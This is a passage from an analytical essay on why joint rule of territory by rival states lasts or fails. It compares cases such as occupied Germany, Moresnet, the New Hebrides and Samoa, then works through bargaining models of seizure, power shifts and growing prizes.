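The four powers that occupied Germany in 1945 are a better comparison because they shared several things at once. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France each governed its own zone. They also formed the Allied Control Council, where their four commanders were to decide matters affecting Germany as a whole. The arrangement was a coimperium rather than a condominium, but the four powers jointly held supreme authority in Germany.

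Occupied Germany was an enormous prize, with more than 60 million people and some of Europe's most important coalfields and factories. An occupier that brought the whole country onto its side would have gained a decisive advantage in Europe, and both the Soviet Union and the Western powers feared that the other would do so.

The council could act only if all four members agreed. They did so quite often on small or uncontroversial matters, such as repealing Nazi laws, regulating telephone charges, making rules against venereal disease and, in February 1947, formally abolishing the state of Prussia. They failed to agree on questions that would shape Germany's future. France obstructed plans for common German institutions from the beginning, which suggests that the Cold War was not the only obstacle. In September 1946 the powers quarrelled over how to share coal among the zones. Britain and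 the United States merged their zones economically in January 1947 and began to plan a currency reform and a West German state. On 20 March 1948 the Soviet commander, Marshal Sokolovsky, walked out, and the council did no further regular work.

The same four powers kept some other bodies running for much longer:

| Joint body | What it dealt with | Years in which all four took part |
|---|---|---|
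| Allied Control Council | Germany as a whole | August 1945 to March 1948 |
| Allied Kommandatura | the city of Berlin | July 1945 to June 1948 |
| Allied Commission for Austria | supervision of the Austrian government | 1945 to 1955 |
| Berlin Air Safety Centre | the safety of flights to and from Berlin | February 1946 to December 1990 |
| Spandau prison | seven convicted Nazi leaders, later only one | July 1947 to August 1987 |

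The Berlin Air Safety Centre occupied fewer than 40 of the 550 rooms in the building where the Control Council had met. Its controllers stayed there for more than four decades after the council stopped working, and the flags of all four powers still flew over the entrance. The powers also took monthly turns guarding the prisoners at Spandau. From 1966 the only inmate was Rudolf Hess, Hitler's former deputy. The Western governments were willing to release him on humanitarian grounds, but the Soviet Union refused, so the four powers kept guarding him until he died in August 1987. They then demolished the prison.

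Hostility between the co-rulers cannot by itself explain why the council collapsed and the prison did not, because the rivals, the city and the period were the same. The rivals even kept working together on air safety while the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and 1949. The value of the prize is an obvious explanation, though the comparison doesn't rule out others.

One possible explanation for why the council failed while joint control of Spandau lasted is that each power could run its own zone of Germany without the others, so it lost little by leaving the council. Another is that requiring unanimity paralysed the council, which needed agreement to act, but kept the prison open, because closing it also needed agreement. The Soviet Union also had a reason to keep the prison open, since guard duty gave its soldiers a regular presence in West Berlin.

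The air corridors to Berlin were extremely important, especially during the blockade. At the air safety centre, however, the rivals shared only flight information and responsibility for preventing collisions, from which nobody gained. In April 1948 a Soviet fighter hit a British airliner near the city, killing all fifteen people aboard the two aircraft. The centre is evidence that rivals can cooperate on a narrow task connected to a valuable prize, which is much easier than ruling the prize together.

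### Moresnet

Moresnet is awkward for the low-stakes claim because Prussia and the Netherlands divided the land that mattered little and shared the part they both wanted. After Napoleon's defeat, both states wanted Moresnet's zinc mine, which at the time had hardly any competitors outside Bristol. Their treaty of 1816 gave the village of Moresnet to the Dutch and a neighbouring village to Prussia. It left 3.5 square kilometres, including the mine, under joint rule until the two states could agree on a final settlement, which they never did.

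The company that worked the mine became the largest zinc producer in Europe, and the district's population rose from 256 in 1815 to 2,275 in 1858. Belgium took over the Dutch share when it broke away from the Netherlands in 1830, and joint rule continued without a serious crisis for as long as the ore lasted.

Moresnet's zinc mine refutes the idea that rivals share only worthless places, but it is weaker evidence against the low-stakes claim if value is measured against the co-rulers' resources. Despite its wealth, the district would have added almost nothing to either state's power. In 1858 it had one inhabitant for about every 8,000 Prussians, and neither state could station an army there. A private company mined the zinc and could sell it on both sides of the border, so annexation would have brought Prussia little more than some tax revenue. From 1839 the great powers also guaranteed Belgium's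 neutrality, so a Prussian attack on Belgian rights would have risked a far larger conflict than a mine could justify.

The arrangement also left its co-rulers few decisions to make jointly. Samuels describes how they kept the French legal codes already in force, which neither could amend alone. Two commissioners supervised the district and appointed its mayor. Litigants in civil cases could choose between a Belgian and a Prussian court. Workers who moved there remained subject to the criminal law of their own country.

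Relations got worse after the ore ran out in the 1880s, though they should have improved if low value makes joint rule easier. Prussia took a harder line from about 1900, and critics accused it of obstructing the administration to force a settlement. One possible reason is that the zinc had given both states an incentive to tolerate an inconvenient arrangement. Without it, they were left with a small, lightly taxed district that attracted distillers and, in 1903, a casino. Kaiser Wilhelm II threatened to partition the territory or hand it to Belgium if the gambling did not stop. His willingness to give it away suggests that he was more irritated by the territory than eager to own it. Germany had also grown much stronger since 1816, which made it easier to put pressure on Belgium.

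Moresnet's decline at least shows that joint rule does not always become more stable as the prize loses value, because a prize can become too small to be worth the trouble of sharing. Even so, joint rule there lasted until the First World War, which Germany did not start over Moresnet.

### Two groups of Pacific islands

The New Hebrides and Samoa were both far from the powers that jointly ruled them, and those powers were competing for colonies in each case, but joint rule had very different results.

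Britain and France took joint control of the New Hebrides in 1906, partly to keep other powers out, as their instructions to officials openly stated the following year. The islands had plantations and some trade but were not important to either empire. The two governments duplicated almost everything, each with its own resident commissioner, police force and jurisdiction over its nationals. A joint court included a neutral judge. The duplication was expensive and often absurd, but Britain and France were allies for most of the period and neither cared enough to push the other out. They quarreled near the end, when France wanted independence to come more slowly than Britain did. A secessionist revolt broke out on Espiritu Santo in 1980, and the new government of Vanuatu ended it with the help of troops from Papua New Guinea.

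Samoa had harbours that Germany, Britain and the United States all wanted for their ships. In March 1889 their warships were facing one another at Apia when a hurricane wrecked most of them. Three months later, in Berlin, the governments agreed to supervise an independent Samoa together. They set up a tribunal that could decide disputes by majority vote, which should have prevented the kind of deadlock that later paralysed the Control Council. But when the Samoan king died in 1898, the powers backed rival successors, and in 1899 American and British ships shelled the side that Germany favoured. The three powers dissolved the arrangement that year.

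The United States then received only the eastern islands, not all of them as Samuels writes. Germany took the larger western islands, and Britain accepted compensation elsewhere. Samuels blames the administration's failure on its uncertain authority, since none of the three powers was sovereign in Samoa. That probably made things worse, but the administration failed over the choice of a king, on which the powers backed opposite sides, and a clearer legal title would not have made them agree.

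### Is it the value that matters?

In these cases, joint rule of valuable places tended to end early or exist only in name. But there are fewer than ten cases, and those with the highest stakes also had the most hostile co-rulers. Austria and Prussia were competing for Germany as a whole, and the occupying powers were competing for Europe. It is hard to tell whether the value of the prize or the rivalry caused joint rule to fail, especially since a valuable prize gives states a reason to become rivals.

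Samuels puts more weight on the belief that sovereignty is indivisible. This belief may explain why governments so rarely chose joint rule, but not why some cases lasted much longer than others in the same period. Prussia seized Schleswig and Holstein but left Moresnet and the frontier rivers alone, even though its doctrine of sovereignty was the same.

Distance may help joint rule last mainly by making a territory less valuable and harder to take. Oregon was remote from both its claimants in 1818, and joint occupation caused little trouble. It became harder to sustain when wagon trains made the journey practical for thousands of settlers. Samoa was just as remote from Berlin and London, but naval powers valued its harbours because they were in the middle of an ocean.

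Poor design is the strongest alternative to the low-stakes explanation. Samuels thinks governments have used condominiums as quick fixes, without the long-term planning they require, and he describes Schleswig-Holstein as a placeholder that lasted until Prussia was strong enough to take over. The difference between Germany and Austria after 1945 supports his view. In Austria, the four occupying powers agreed in 1946 that most new laws would take effect unless all four objected. Disagreement among them therefore left the Austrian government free to act, whereas in Germany it stopped the Allied council from acting. The Austrian arrangement lasted ten years and ended by treaty.

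But design depends partly on the stakes. The four powers could give Austria such a rule because it already had a single national government that all four recognised. They never managed to create one for Germany because each feared what a united Germany might become. Austria and Prussia had little reason to write a careful constitution for the duchies when Prussia intended to annex them. Bad design probably shortened some of these arrangements, but governments are more likely to design badly when each hopes to end up with the whole territory.

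The four powers ran Spandau and the air safety centre together through some of the worst years of the Cold War, which counts against Lauterpacht's view that only states on cooperative terms can make joint rule work. Neither was a condominium, though, and neither involved governing a population. Britain and France were on good terms but kept an unusually complicated arrangement in the New Hebrides for 74 years, which counts against his view that friendly states will find something simpler. His remark is more convincing for places like Germany, where co-rulers constantly had to make important decisions together. Goodwill and low stakes may partly substitute for each other, so that friendly states can manage a valuable prize and hostile states can manage a trivial one.

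### Agreements that ask little

Joint rule may last when it demands little from the co-rulers, whatever the territory is worth. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) make a similar argument about treaties in general in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* Other scholars had concluded that enforcement was not very important because states usually keep their treaties even without much of it. Downs and his co-authors reply that states may comply because most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway.

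A deep agreement is one that requires a large departure from what states would do without it. Deeper agreements can bring larger benefits, but they make cheating more rewarding, so they need a stronger threat of punishment to hold. Suppose two countries agree to lower a tariff from 20 to 19 per cent. Neither gains much by breaking the promise, so a mild penalty will probably be enough to make both keep it. If they agree to remove the tariff altogether, each has more to gain by secretly protecting its own industries, and the same penalty may no longer be enough. A high rate of compliance with the first kind of treaty is therefore weak evidence that states would comply with the second.

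In joint rule, the value of the prize is separate from the depth of the sharing, meaning how much the rivals must agree on. Oregon before 1843 was a large territory under a very shallow agreement, which required each state only to tolerate the other's traders. The air safety centre was a shallow agreement about a valuable route. Joint government of Germany was deep, because it required four states to agree on an economy and a political system for tens of millions of people. The long survival of shallow arrangements is therefore weak evidence that deeper ones would last, even for the same territory.

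However, a rise in the value of the prize can make an agreement deeper without anyone renegotiating it. An agreement to leave a worthless island alone is shallow because nobody wants to do anything with it. As Oregon became more valuable, the old terms became much harder to keep, because keeping them would have required the American government to hold back its own settlers.

### What the data on territorial claims add

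The Issue Correlates of War project, a political science database of disagreements between states, covers many more cases. It records territorial claims since 1816 and scores the importance of each from 0 to 12, based on factors such as resources, strategic position, population and historical or ethnic ties. *Bones of Contention* (Hensel, Mitchell, Sowers and Thyne, 2008) uses the project's data to compare disputes over territory, maritime zones and rivers, mainly in the Americas and Western Europe.

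They found that more important claims were more likely to lead to militarised conflict, which includes threats and displays of force as well as fighting. States were also more likely to try to settle these claims peacefully. Both results held when they compared territory with less important issues, and more important claims with less important ones of the same kind. Earlier fighting over a claim and earlier failed settlements also made further action more likely.

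The results support the general link between value and conflict, but they do not test joint rule directly. Most of the claims concerned territory that one state held and another wanted, and there are too few condominiums to analyse in the same way. The scoring also combines sources of wealth, sources of power and national attachment, so one cannot tell from a high score which of them made a claim dangerous. States may also describe a place as more important because they are already fighting over it, although scores based on features such as population and location reduce that problem.

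The finding about peaceful attempts fits the historical cases better than a simple rule that valuable prizes cause wars. Britain and the United States left the Oregon question open for decades and settled it by treaty once settlers had made it important. Austria and Prussia tried a negotiated division at Gastein and went to war ten months later. In each case, the territory's value gave the co-rulers a reason to settle who owned it. Whether they ended joint rule by treaty or by force depended on other things, including how easily they could divide the prize and what else they were disputing.

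## Why would a bigger prize make joint rule harder to keep?

Rivals fight more often over important territory than over unimportant territory, but the reason is not obvious. A bigger prize gives each co-ruler more to gain by taking all of it, but also more to lose, because a failed attempt forfeits a more valuable half. Bargaining models help show when a bigger prize increases the temptation more than the risk.

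### The bargaining range

Suppose two equally strong states dispute a prize worth 100 to each of them. A war would give the winner the whole prize and cost each side 10. Each state has an even chance of winning, so it can expect 50 minus 10, or 40, from a war. Both would therefore prefer any division between 40–60 and 60–40 to fighting. These divisions make up the bargaining range. Its width, 20, equals the two sides' combined costs of war, because that is what they save by settling.

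If the first state would win a war with probability p, the prize is worth W, and war costs the two states c₁ and c₂, both prefer a peaceful deal that gives the first state between pW − c₁ and pW + c₂. Fearon used this model in 1995 to argue that such a deal nearly always exists. If the costs are fixed, the range stays c₁ + c₂ wide as the prize grows, so it shrinks as a share of the prize.

Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, assumes instead that war destroys a fraction d of the prize. If the first state would win a war with probability p, both states prefer a deal to war when the first state's share is between p(1−d) and p(1−d) + d of the whole. This range is d wide whatever the size of the prize, so a bigger prize leaves proportionally as much room for a deal as a small one.

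| Worth of the prize | Acceptable shares if war costs each side 10 | Acceptable shares if war destroys a fifth of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 to 60 | 40 to 60 |
| 1,000 | 490 to 510 | 400 to 600 |
| 10,000 | 4,990 to 5,010 | 4,000 to 6,000 |

A bigger prize alone does not make war rational under either assumption, because an equal split is always among the deals both rivals prefer to war. Powell shows that such deals exist even when the prize is indivisible, because the rivals could draw lots with the same odds as the war and avoid the fighting.

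When the range of deals that both sides prefer to war is narrow relative to the prize, there is less room for mistakes. Suppose each side believes it has a 52 per cent chance of winning, although they cannot both be right. If the prize is worth 100 and war costs each side 10, each expects 42 from a war, and they can still find a division that gives both of them more. If the prize is worth 1,000, each expects 510, and no division can satisfy both. With these numbers, no deal is possible once the prize is worth more than 500. If war instead destroyed a fifth of the prize, each side would have to put its own chances above 62.5 per cent to rule out a deal, whatever the prize was worth.

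Fearon argues that rational states can disagree like this only if each has private information about its strength or resolve. Talking may not resolve the disagreement, because each side has a reason to bluff for better terms. Powell finds this a poor explanation for long conflicts, in which each side has had time to learn what the other can do. Co-rulers who have run a place together for decades should also know each other fairly well, so misjudgement explains the failure of new arrangements better than that of old ones.

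### The stake limit

A deal that both sides prefer to an ordinary war may still collapse if either could do much better by striking first. Fearon's gunslingers were in this position. A simple model, which uses elements from Fearon and Powell but is not theirs, gives the size of prize at which such deals can start to collapse.

Suppose the prize yields an income of V each year, which two co-rulers split equally. Either can try to seize the whole prize, at a cost of c and with probability q of success. The attacker keeps all the income for good if the attempt succeeds and gets nothing if it fails. Such a seizure is decisive, meaning that nobody can reverse or punish it once it has succeeded.

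Comparing a cost today with income over many years requires a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of 1 unit received a year from now. If δ is 0.95, next year's unit is worth 0.95 today and the following year's is worth about 0.90. An income of 1 a year for ever, starting now, is worth 1/(1−δ), or 20. A patient state has a discount factor close to 1.

Sharing for ever is worth V/2 a year, or V/(2(1−δ)) in total. Seizing the prize is worth qV/(1−δ) − c. A co-ruler prefers to go on sharing as long as

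V/(2(1−δ)) ≥ qV/(1−δ) − c.

Collecting the terms in V gives

V ≤ c(1−δ)/(q−½).

The right-hand side is the stake limit, the largest prize the two co-rulers will keep sharing. The term q−½ is the seizure advantage, the amount by which the attacker's chance of success exceeds one half. With c = 10, δ = 0.95 and q = 0.7, the limit is 10 × 0.05 / 0.2 = 2.5 a year. If the prize yields 2 a year, sharing is worth 20 and seizing is worth 18, so the co-rulers share. If it yields 4, sharing is worth 40 but seizing is worth 46, so sharing breaks down.

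The limit is very sensitive to the other numbers:

| Assumptions | Stake limit (income a year) |
|---|---|
| c = 10, δ = 0.95, q = 0.7 | 2.5 |
| seizure costs twice as much (c = 20) | 5 |
| seizure is barely favoured (q = 0.55) | 10 |
| seizure is nearly certain to succeed (q = 0.9) | 1.25 |
| co-rulers are more patient (δ = 0.99) | 0.5 |
| co-rulers are less patient (δ = 0.8) | 10 |

If q, the attacker's chance of winning, is one half or less, the co-rulers could share a prize of any size. An attacker would win at most half the prize on average and would also lose something in the attempt.

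Patience lowers the limit on how large the prize can be before joint rule fails, although it usually helps cooperation. Powell (2004) points out in *The Inefficient Use of Power* that players who repeat the same unchanging game can always sustain cooperation if they care enough about the future, because each fears losing the benefits of later rounds. A decisive seizure removes that fear by ending the game. A patient co-ruler then gives more weight to the future years of sole ownership, while the loss from seizing power occurs only once.

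Changing the split would not help if both co-rulers could strike equally well, because giving one more than half would leave the other with less to lose and a stronger reason to attack. If only one co-ruler can seize the prize, however, an unequal split can work however large the prize is. With a prize worth 1,000 in total and the same cost and odds as before, the stronger side expects 690 from a seizure, so it will leave the arrangement alone if it already receives 69 per cent. This may be why the unequal arrangements in Maastricht and Sudan lasted so long.

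A prize below the limit is not necessarily safe. When the prize yields 2 a year, a co-ruler that trusts its partner does better to share. But if it expects the partner to attack next year, and defending would also cost 10, waiting is worth only about 3, made up of this year's income of 1 and a 30 per cent chance of keeping a prize worth 40, less the cost of fighting. Attacking now is worth 18. Mutual fear could therefore end an arrangement that both rivals wanted to keep. Powell regards this kind of explanation as weak unless someone can also say why the rivals would end up with the worse outcome when a better one was available. Still, the risk is a reason to treat the stake limit as a maximum and not as a guarantee.

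### When fighting damages the prize

The stake limit depends on the assumption that a seizure costs the same whatever the prize is worth. If a seizure instead destroys a fraction d of the prize, a successful attacker keeps only 1−d of it, and sharing holds as long as

q(1−d) ≤ ½.

The size of the prize, V, has dropped out of the condition, so it no longer matters. If an attacker has a 70 per cent chance of winning (q = 0.7), co-rulers will share a prize of any size if a seizure would destroy at least 29 per cent of it. If a seizure would destroy only 20 per cent, an attacker can expect 56 per cent of the prize instead of the 50 per cent it already has, so even a tiny prize is worth seizing. This is Powell's condition for attacks that exploit a first-strike advantage, applied to two evenly matched sides.

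Real seizures usually involve both a fixed cost and damage proportional to the prize. Adding damage of 20 per cent to the fixed cost of 10 raises the stake limit in the example from 2.5 to about 8.3, so the size of the prize still matters, but less. Rivals also tend to spend more on fighting for a prize they value more, so the cost rises with its value even if the fighting leaves it intact.

Powell thinks it is perhaps more natural to assume that a war between states costs a fraction of the prize's value. If the cost is fixed instead, it oddly becomes almost negligible relative to the stakes as states become more patient. But co-rulers already have officials or soldiers inside the prize, so they may be able to take it without wrecking it. Prussia took Holstein that way in 1866, and the real cost came from the wider war and had little to do with the duchy's value. Fixed costs therefore seem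 a better approximation for joint rule than for war in general.

A valuable prize may also be expensive to guard. Most bargaining models leave out this cost, but Powell shows that it can cause a war even without a shift in power. Suppose two patient states together spend 12 per cent of their combined resources every year on deterring each other, while a war would destroy 10 per cent. At least one will prefer to fight, because victory would end the spending. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. Co-rulers who each had to keep a large garrison in the prize would face a smaller version of the same problem.

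### Prizes that change the balance of power

So far the prize has been only a source of income, like the vineyard that two kingdoms shared. In Fearon's 1996 model, the prize also affects who would win a war. Two states divide a territory. If state 1 holds a share x, it would win a war with probability p(x), which rises with x. In each period state 1 proposes a new division, and state 2 either accepts it or fights a war that permanently eliminates one of them. A state that accepts a smaller share may therefore be weaker in the next period.

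Fearon proves that if small changes in territory cause only small changes in the odds of winning a war, the states never fight, even though each concession invites another. State 1 can always find a demand small enough that state 2 would rather accept it than fight. The long-run outcome depends on how strongly territory affects those odds.

The table applies Fearon's formulas to states that start with equal shares. It assumes that δ is 0.95, that each extra unit of income is worth the same, and that a war would cost state 2 one year's income from the whole territory.

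| Effect of territory on the odds | State 1's chance of winning with 60% of the territory | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | State 1 gains 5 points at once and then stops |
| weak | 55% | The division settles at 60–40 |
| proportional | 60% | State 1 gains a quarter of a point each period until it has everything |
| strong | 70% | State 1 takes everything in a little over 70 periods |

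State 1 does slightly better throughout because it makes the offers. With no power effect, it uses that advantage once, and neither side has a reason to reopen the deal. With a proportional effect, state 2 resists harder, because giving up land now means giving up more later. Each demand is a twentieth as large as the single demand in the first case, but state 1 keeps making them. After 20 periods it has gained as much as it would have without a power effect, and after about 200 it has eliminated its rival.

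A weak power effect leads to a stable division because a state that gives up land loses income faster than it loses strength. Each concession makes it more willing to fight, until the other side cannot safely ask for more. With a strong power effect, each concession makes the next one harder to refuse, so the starting division decides the outcome. In the example, state 1 wins everything if it starts with more than 45 per cent of the territory and ends up with almost nothing if it starts with less. Fearon shows that broadly the same patterns hold under many other bargaining procedures, as long as the division keeps moving in one direction and the starting shares are not too close to the tipping point.

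Joint rule can fail without a war or even a crisis. A co-ruler might take over the customs house one year and the harbour a few years later, and its partner might reasonably decide each time that the loss was too small to fight over. In the long run, the partner is safe from this only if such gains add little to the co-ruler's power.

War becomes possible when p(x), the odds of winning, jumps with a small change in territory, as can happen when a river crossing or mountain pass changes hands. State 1 then cannot make a demand that shifts the odds only slightly, and it cannot credibly promise not to exploit its advantage. State 2 may prefer to fight while it still holds the pass. This happens only if one side is already dissatisfied, meaning that it would rather fight than live with the present division forever.

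Fearon finds that even a small jump can cause a war if the states are patient enough. Powell shows that this depends partly on who makes the offers. If the state making the offers must buy off a dissatisfied rival, and war destroys a fraction d of the benefits, the jump must be larger than d/(1−d) to cause a war. If war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, for example, the jump must be more than 25 percentage points. Powell considers a jump that large less plausible than the small ones that rivers and mountains usually cause.

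Fearon also considers prizes that states can transfer only in lumps. Patient states may then fight rather than give up even the smallest lump, because the loss would last for ever. He finds that war is most likely when power is moderately out of balance. When the states are roughly equal, neither is dissatisfied enough to fight, and when one is overwhelmingly stronger, the division usually already reflects its strength. This matters for joint rule because authority often comes in lumps. Two states can split tax revenue in any proportion, but command of a fortress is harder to divide.

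### How fast power has to shift

In Fearon's model, power shifts because of what the states give each other. It can also shift because one of them grows faster. Powell considers a rising state and a declining one that bargain over territory, where the rising state's chance of winning a war, p, goes up by Δ in each of several periods. The declining state attacks if

δΔ > (1−δ)p + d + δr,

where d and r are the declining and the rising state's costs of war, measured against a prize that yields 1 a period.

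Suppose δ is 0.95, the whole prize is worth 20, the two states are now equally strong, and war would cost each of them a tenth of the prize. The declining state can secure 8 by fighting now, which is half the prize minus its war costs. If the rising state's chance of winning goes up to 75 per cent next year, it could then secure 13 by fighting, so it will never leave its rival more than 7. Even if the declining state received all of this year's income of 1 as compensation, waiting would be worth at most 7.65 to it today, so it attacks. If the rising state's chance goes up only to 70 per cent, waiting could be worth as much as 8.6, and a peaceful deal remains possible. The declining state attacks if its rival's chance of winning rises by more than about 23 percentage points in a single period.

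The speed of the shift matters more than its total size. A rise of 25 points spread evenly over five years would not meet the condition, because the rising state could compensate its rival as it rose. Powell doubted that differences in economic growth shift military power fast enough to cause wars through this mechanism, although he admitted that realistic values for such simple models are very hard to find.

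The same cost of war is a smaller share of a bigger prize. In the example, war costs each side 0.1 of the prize, which is a one-off cost of 10 when the whole prize is worth 100. If the prize is worth 1,000 and a war still costs each side 10, that share falls to 0.01. The rise needed to trigger a war then drops from about 23 points to about 5, so the gradual rise that was harmless when the prize was small would now be enough to cause a war.

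For very patient states, Powell's condition is that war becomes attractive when the shift in the odds, multiplied by the value of everything the war would decide, exceeds the two sides' combined costs of fighting. The stake limit follows the same rule. A co-ruler has a 70 per cent chance of seizing the prize if it strikes first but only a 30 per cent chance if its partner does, so waiting risks a shift of 40 points. At the stake limit the prize is worth 50 in total, and 40 per cent of 50 is 20, which equals the two co-rulers' combined costs of a seizure at 10 each. Powell makes the general point that a state that declines to strike first gives its rival a sudden increase in power.

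### Bargaining over power itself

If shifts in power cause wars, the rising state has a reason to slow its own rise. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why rivals do not negotiate over the source of the shift as well as territory. In his model, two states bargain over both territory and military capabilities, which determine who would win a war but have no other value. He proves that they never fight, however large or fast the shift would have been without a deal, because a state that has scrapped its weapons does not need to promise not to use them. In Powell's example, the rising state could give up enough weapons to keep its chance of winning at 65 per cent, and the two sides could then find a deal.

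Chadefaux's main example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. The United States was on course to overtake the British navy, and the agreement involved destroying fifteen existing ships and eleven unfinished ones. Britain and the United States did not fight, but they might have stayed at peace without the treaty. The limits ended after Japan, which wanted to expand, gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving.

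He also mentions that the French prime minister, René Viviani, ordered troops on 30 July 1914 to pull back ten kilometres from the German border. General Joffre later reversed the order, and the two countries were at war within days. A concession that a state can undo in a week does little to restrain it. The limit on fortresses in Andorra was a better safeguard, since a fortress takes years to build and is hard to hide.

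Chadefaux gives several reasons why such deals can fail. States cannot hand over some kinds of strength, such as experience or knowledge, though he thinks these usually matter only when combined with equipment, which states can give up. Other kinds, such as a first nuclear weapon, cannot be divided. Giving up strength to reassure one rival also weakens a state against its others, which may do it more harm than the war it is trying to avoid. Domestic politics can get in the way too. A would-be assassin shot the Japanese prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, in 1930 after he had signed a further naval agreement. And a new leader may not feel bound by his predecessor's restraint.

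The most important limit on joint rule arises when the prize is itself the source of power, so that a state cannot give up strength without giving up income. Fearon found that war never happens here if the odds of winning change smoothly, but he assumed that both states were equally patient. Chadefaux shows that war can occur if they are not. A declining state that cares about the future will want a large concession now to make up for its later weakness. An impatient rising state will refuse because it does not value the later gains enough to make that concession. He suggests that a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy may be the most dangerous combination, on the uncertain assumption that autocrats are more patient. He admits that a state's patience is hard to observe, which makes the idea hard to test.

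Chadefaux's peaceful result therefore applies best when co-rulers can separate the prize's military value from its other benefits. The two kingdoms with a mountain pass between them could agree to keep soldiers out and still share the grazing. This would stop the pass from affecting the odds of winning a war only if neither kingdom could occupy it before the other had time to react. If one could occupy it overnight, that kingdom would still have an advantage from being able to seize it, despite the treaty.

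### Which kind of low stakes matters

In these models, a prize's value and its effect on power influence joint rule in different ways. Rivals can safely share a prize that does not affect power, such as the vineyard, however valuable it is, unless one of them has a good chance of seizing it. In that case, a bigger prize makes joint rule harder to keep to the extent that a seizure is decisive and the losses it causes do not grow with the prize. The vineyard could become too valuable to share if one raid could settle its ownership for good, but not if the raiders would probably burn the vines.

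A prize worth little in itself can still endanger joint rule if holding it greatly changes the odds in the next war. The mountain pass was worth about 100 units to either kingdom because it changed those odds by ten points. That is far more than the 20 units the two kingdoms would lose by fighting, 10 each. If the pass changed the odds by only one point, it would be worth 10 units, and fighting over it would not be worthwhile. The value of the grazing hardly matters in either case.

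The theory therefore gives more support to defining "low stakes" as a prize that adds little to its holder's power than as a prize of low value. It supports low value as a separate condition mainly where one side could seize the prize permanently and with little loss. Under these models, rivals should be able to share a prize like Moresnet's zinc mine, which was valuable but gave neither state a military advantage worth having.

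## Does a fast-growing prize make sharing easier or harder?

Britain and the United States could leave Oregon open while it was worth little to either. Once settlers made it valuable, the arrangement lasted only three more years. Growth raises the value of the future to both co-rulers, but its effect on joint rule depends on what follows a seizure. It increases the reward for seizing the prize early if the attacker can keep it for good, but increases what the attacker stands to lose if the victim can recover the prize and punish the attacker.

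### When a seizure is final

In the running example, a seizure costs 10 and has a 70 per cent chance of success, δ is 0.95, and the stake limit on the yearly income V is 2.5.

Now suppose that the income grows at a rate g. Next year's income is 1+g times as large as this year's, but a co-ruler values each unit of it at only δ today. Each year's income is therefore worth δ(1+g) times as much as the one before, and δ(1+g) replaces δ in the stake limit:

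V ≤ c(1−δ(1+g))/(q−½).

With growth of 4 per cent, δ(1+g) is 0.988, and the limit falls to 10 × 0.012 / 0.2 = 0.6.

| Growth of the prize each year | Stake limit at the start (income a year) |
|---|---|
| none | 2.5 |
| 1% | 2.0 |
| 2% | 1.6 |
| 3% | 1.1 |
| 4% | 0.6 |
| 5% | 0.1 |
| above about 5.3% | no prize is small enough |

If the income grows by more than about 5.3 per cent a year, δ(1+g) is greater than 1, and each year's income is worth more today than the previous year's. The total then has no upper bound, so no fixed cost can deter a seizure. No prize grows that fast for ever, but a short burst of growth has a similar effect. If the income grew by 30 per cent a year for ten years and then stopped growing, the limit at the start would be about 0.26, roughly a tenth of what it is without growth.

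Joint rule can fail even when the prize starts below the limit. A prize that yields 0.4 a year and grows by 4 per cent a year will pass the limit of 0.6 in the eleventh year. A co-ruler that trusted its partner never to attack would wait much longer, until the prize yielded 2.5 a year, because until then delaying the cost of a seizure is worth more than the extra income. But its partner can make the same calculation, and a co-ruler that expects an attack next year can secure about 13 by striking now and less than 1 by waiting. Each therefore wants to strike a year before the other, which moves the seizure back year by year to the start. In principle, any steady growth rules out lasting joint rule if the cost and odds of a seizure never change.

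In practice, the losses from seizing a prize change. If they grow as fast as the prize, a prize that starts below 0.6 stays below the limit. If a seizure always destroys a fixed fraction of the prize, growth makes no difference. A growing prize is therefore most dangerous when the means of defending it do not grow too. In Oregon, settlers made the land both more valuable to the United States and easier for it to take.

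### When the victim can hit back

Now suppose that a co-ruler can grab the whole income for one year, after which its partner shuts it out for good. The grab is worth V, and sharing for ever is worth V/(2(1−δ(1+g))). Sharing is better as long as

δ(1+g) ≥ ½.

The size of the prize no longer affects whether co-rulers share it, and growth now makes sharing easier. Co-rulers with a δ of 0.95 would go on sharing even if the prize shrank by 47 per cent a year. Very impatient co-rulers, with a δ of 0.4, would not share a constant prize but would share one that grew by at least 25 per cent a year.

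Most seizures fall between these two cases, because the victim needs some years to recover. If the attacker holds the whole prize for k years and then loses everything, sharing is better as long as [δ(1+g)]^k is at least ½. Without growth, the victim must be able to recover within about 13 years to deter a seizure. With growth of 4 per cent, the limit is about 57 years. Above about 5.3 per cent, no temporary seizure is better than sharing, however long it lasts, although no fixed cost deters a permanent one.

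Growth makes sharing easier only if an attacker ends up worse off than a faithful partner. After about seven years of sole rule in Cyprus, Emperor Basil I went back to receiving half of its taxes. If the worst outcome for an attacker is a return to the old terms after the fighting ends, it gains from every year it holds the prize, and only the losses from fighting deter it. In that case, growth makes attacking more tempting.

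Some prizes let a faction that seizes them escape retaliation. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) gives the example of factions that agree to share power after a civil war, since one that takes over the state may eliminate its opponents or weaken them permanently. If factions share a province's taxes, a cheated faction that still has its own army can try to take them back.

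### Cartels in booms

Economists have worked out the reversible case in detail for cartels, groups of firms that keep prices high through an understanding they cannot enforce in court. If one firm cuts its price, the others can punish it with a price war. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) argue in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* that such firms often find it harder to cooperate when demand is high.

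Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, consider firms that know current demand before they set their prices. A firm that slightly undercuts the others captures the whole market for one period, after which the price falls to cost forever. Demand varies at random, so high demand in one period does not make high demand in the next more likely. A boom therefore raises the reward for cheating but leaves the punishment unchanged.

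Suppose that two firms usually earn 5 each per year. A cheat would earn 10 this year, 5 more than usual, and nothing afterwards. If δ is 0.6, the lost future profits are worth 7.5 today, so neither firm cheats. In a rare boom, each could earn 10 by keeping prices high, but a cheat would gain an extra 10 and still lose only 7.5. The firms can prevent cheating by lowering their prices until each earns 7.5. In this model they never fight a price war, because they give up some profit in the best years to keep cheating unattractive. Co-rulers could similarly leave part of an unusually rich year's income uncollected, or spend it on something that neither could seize.

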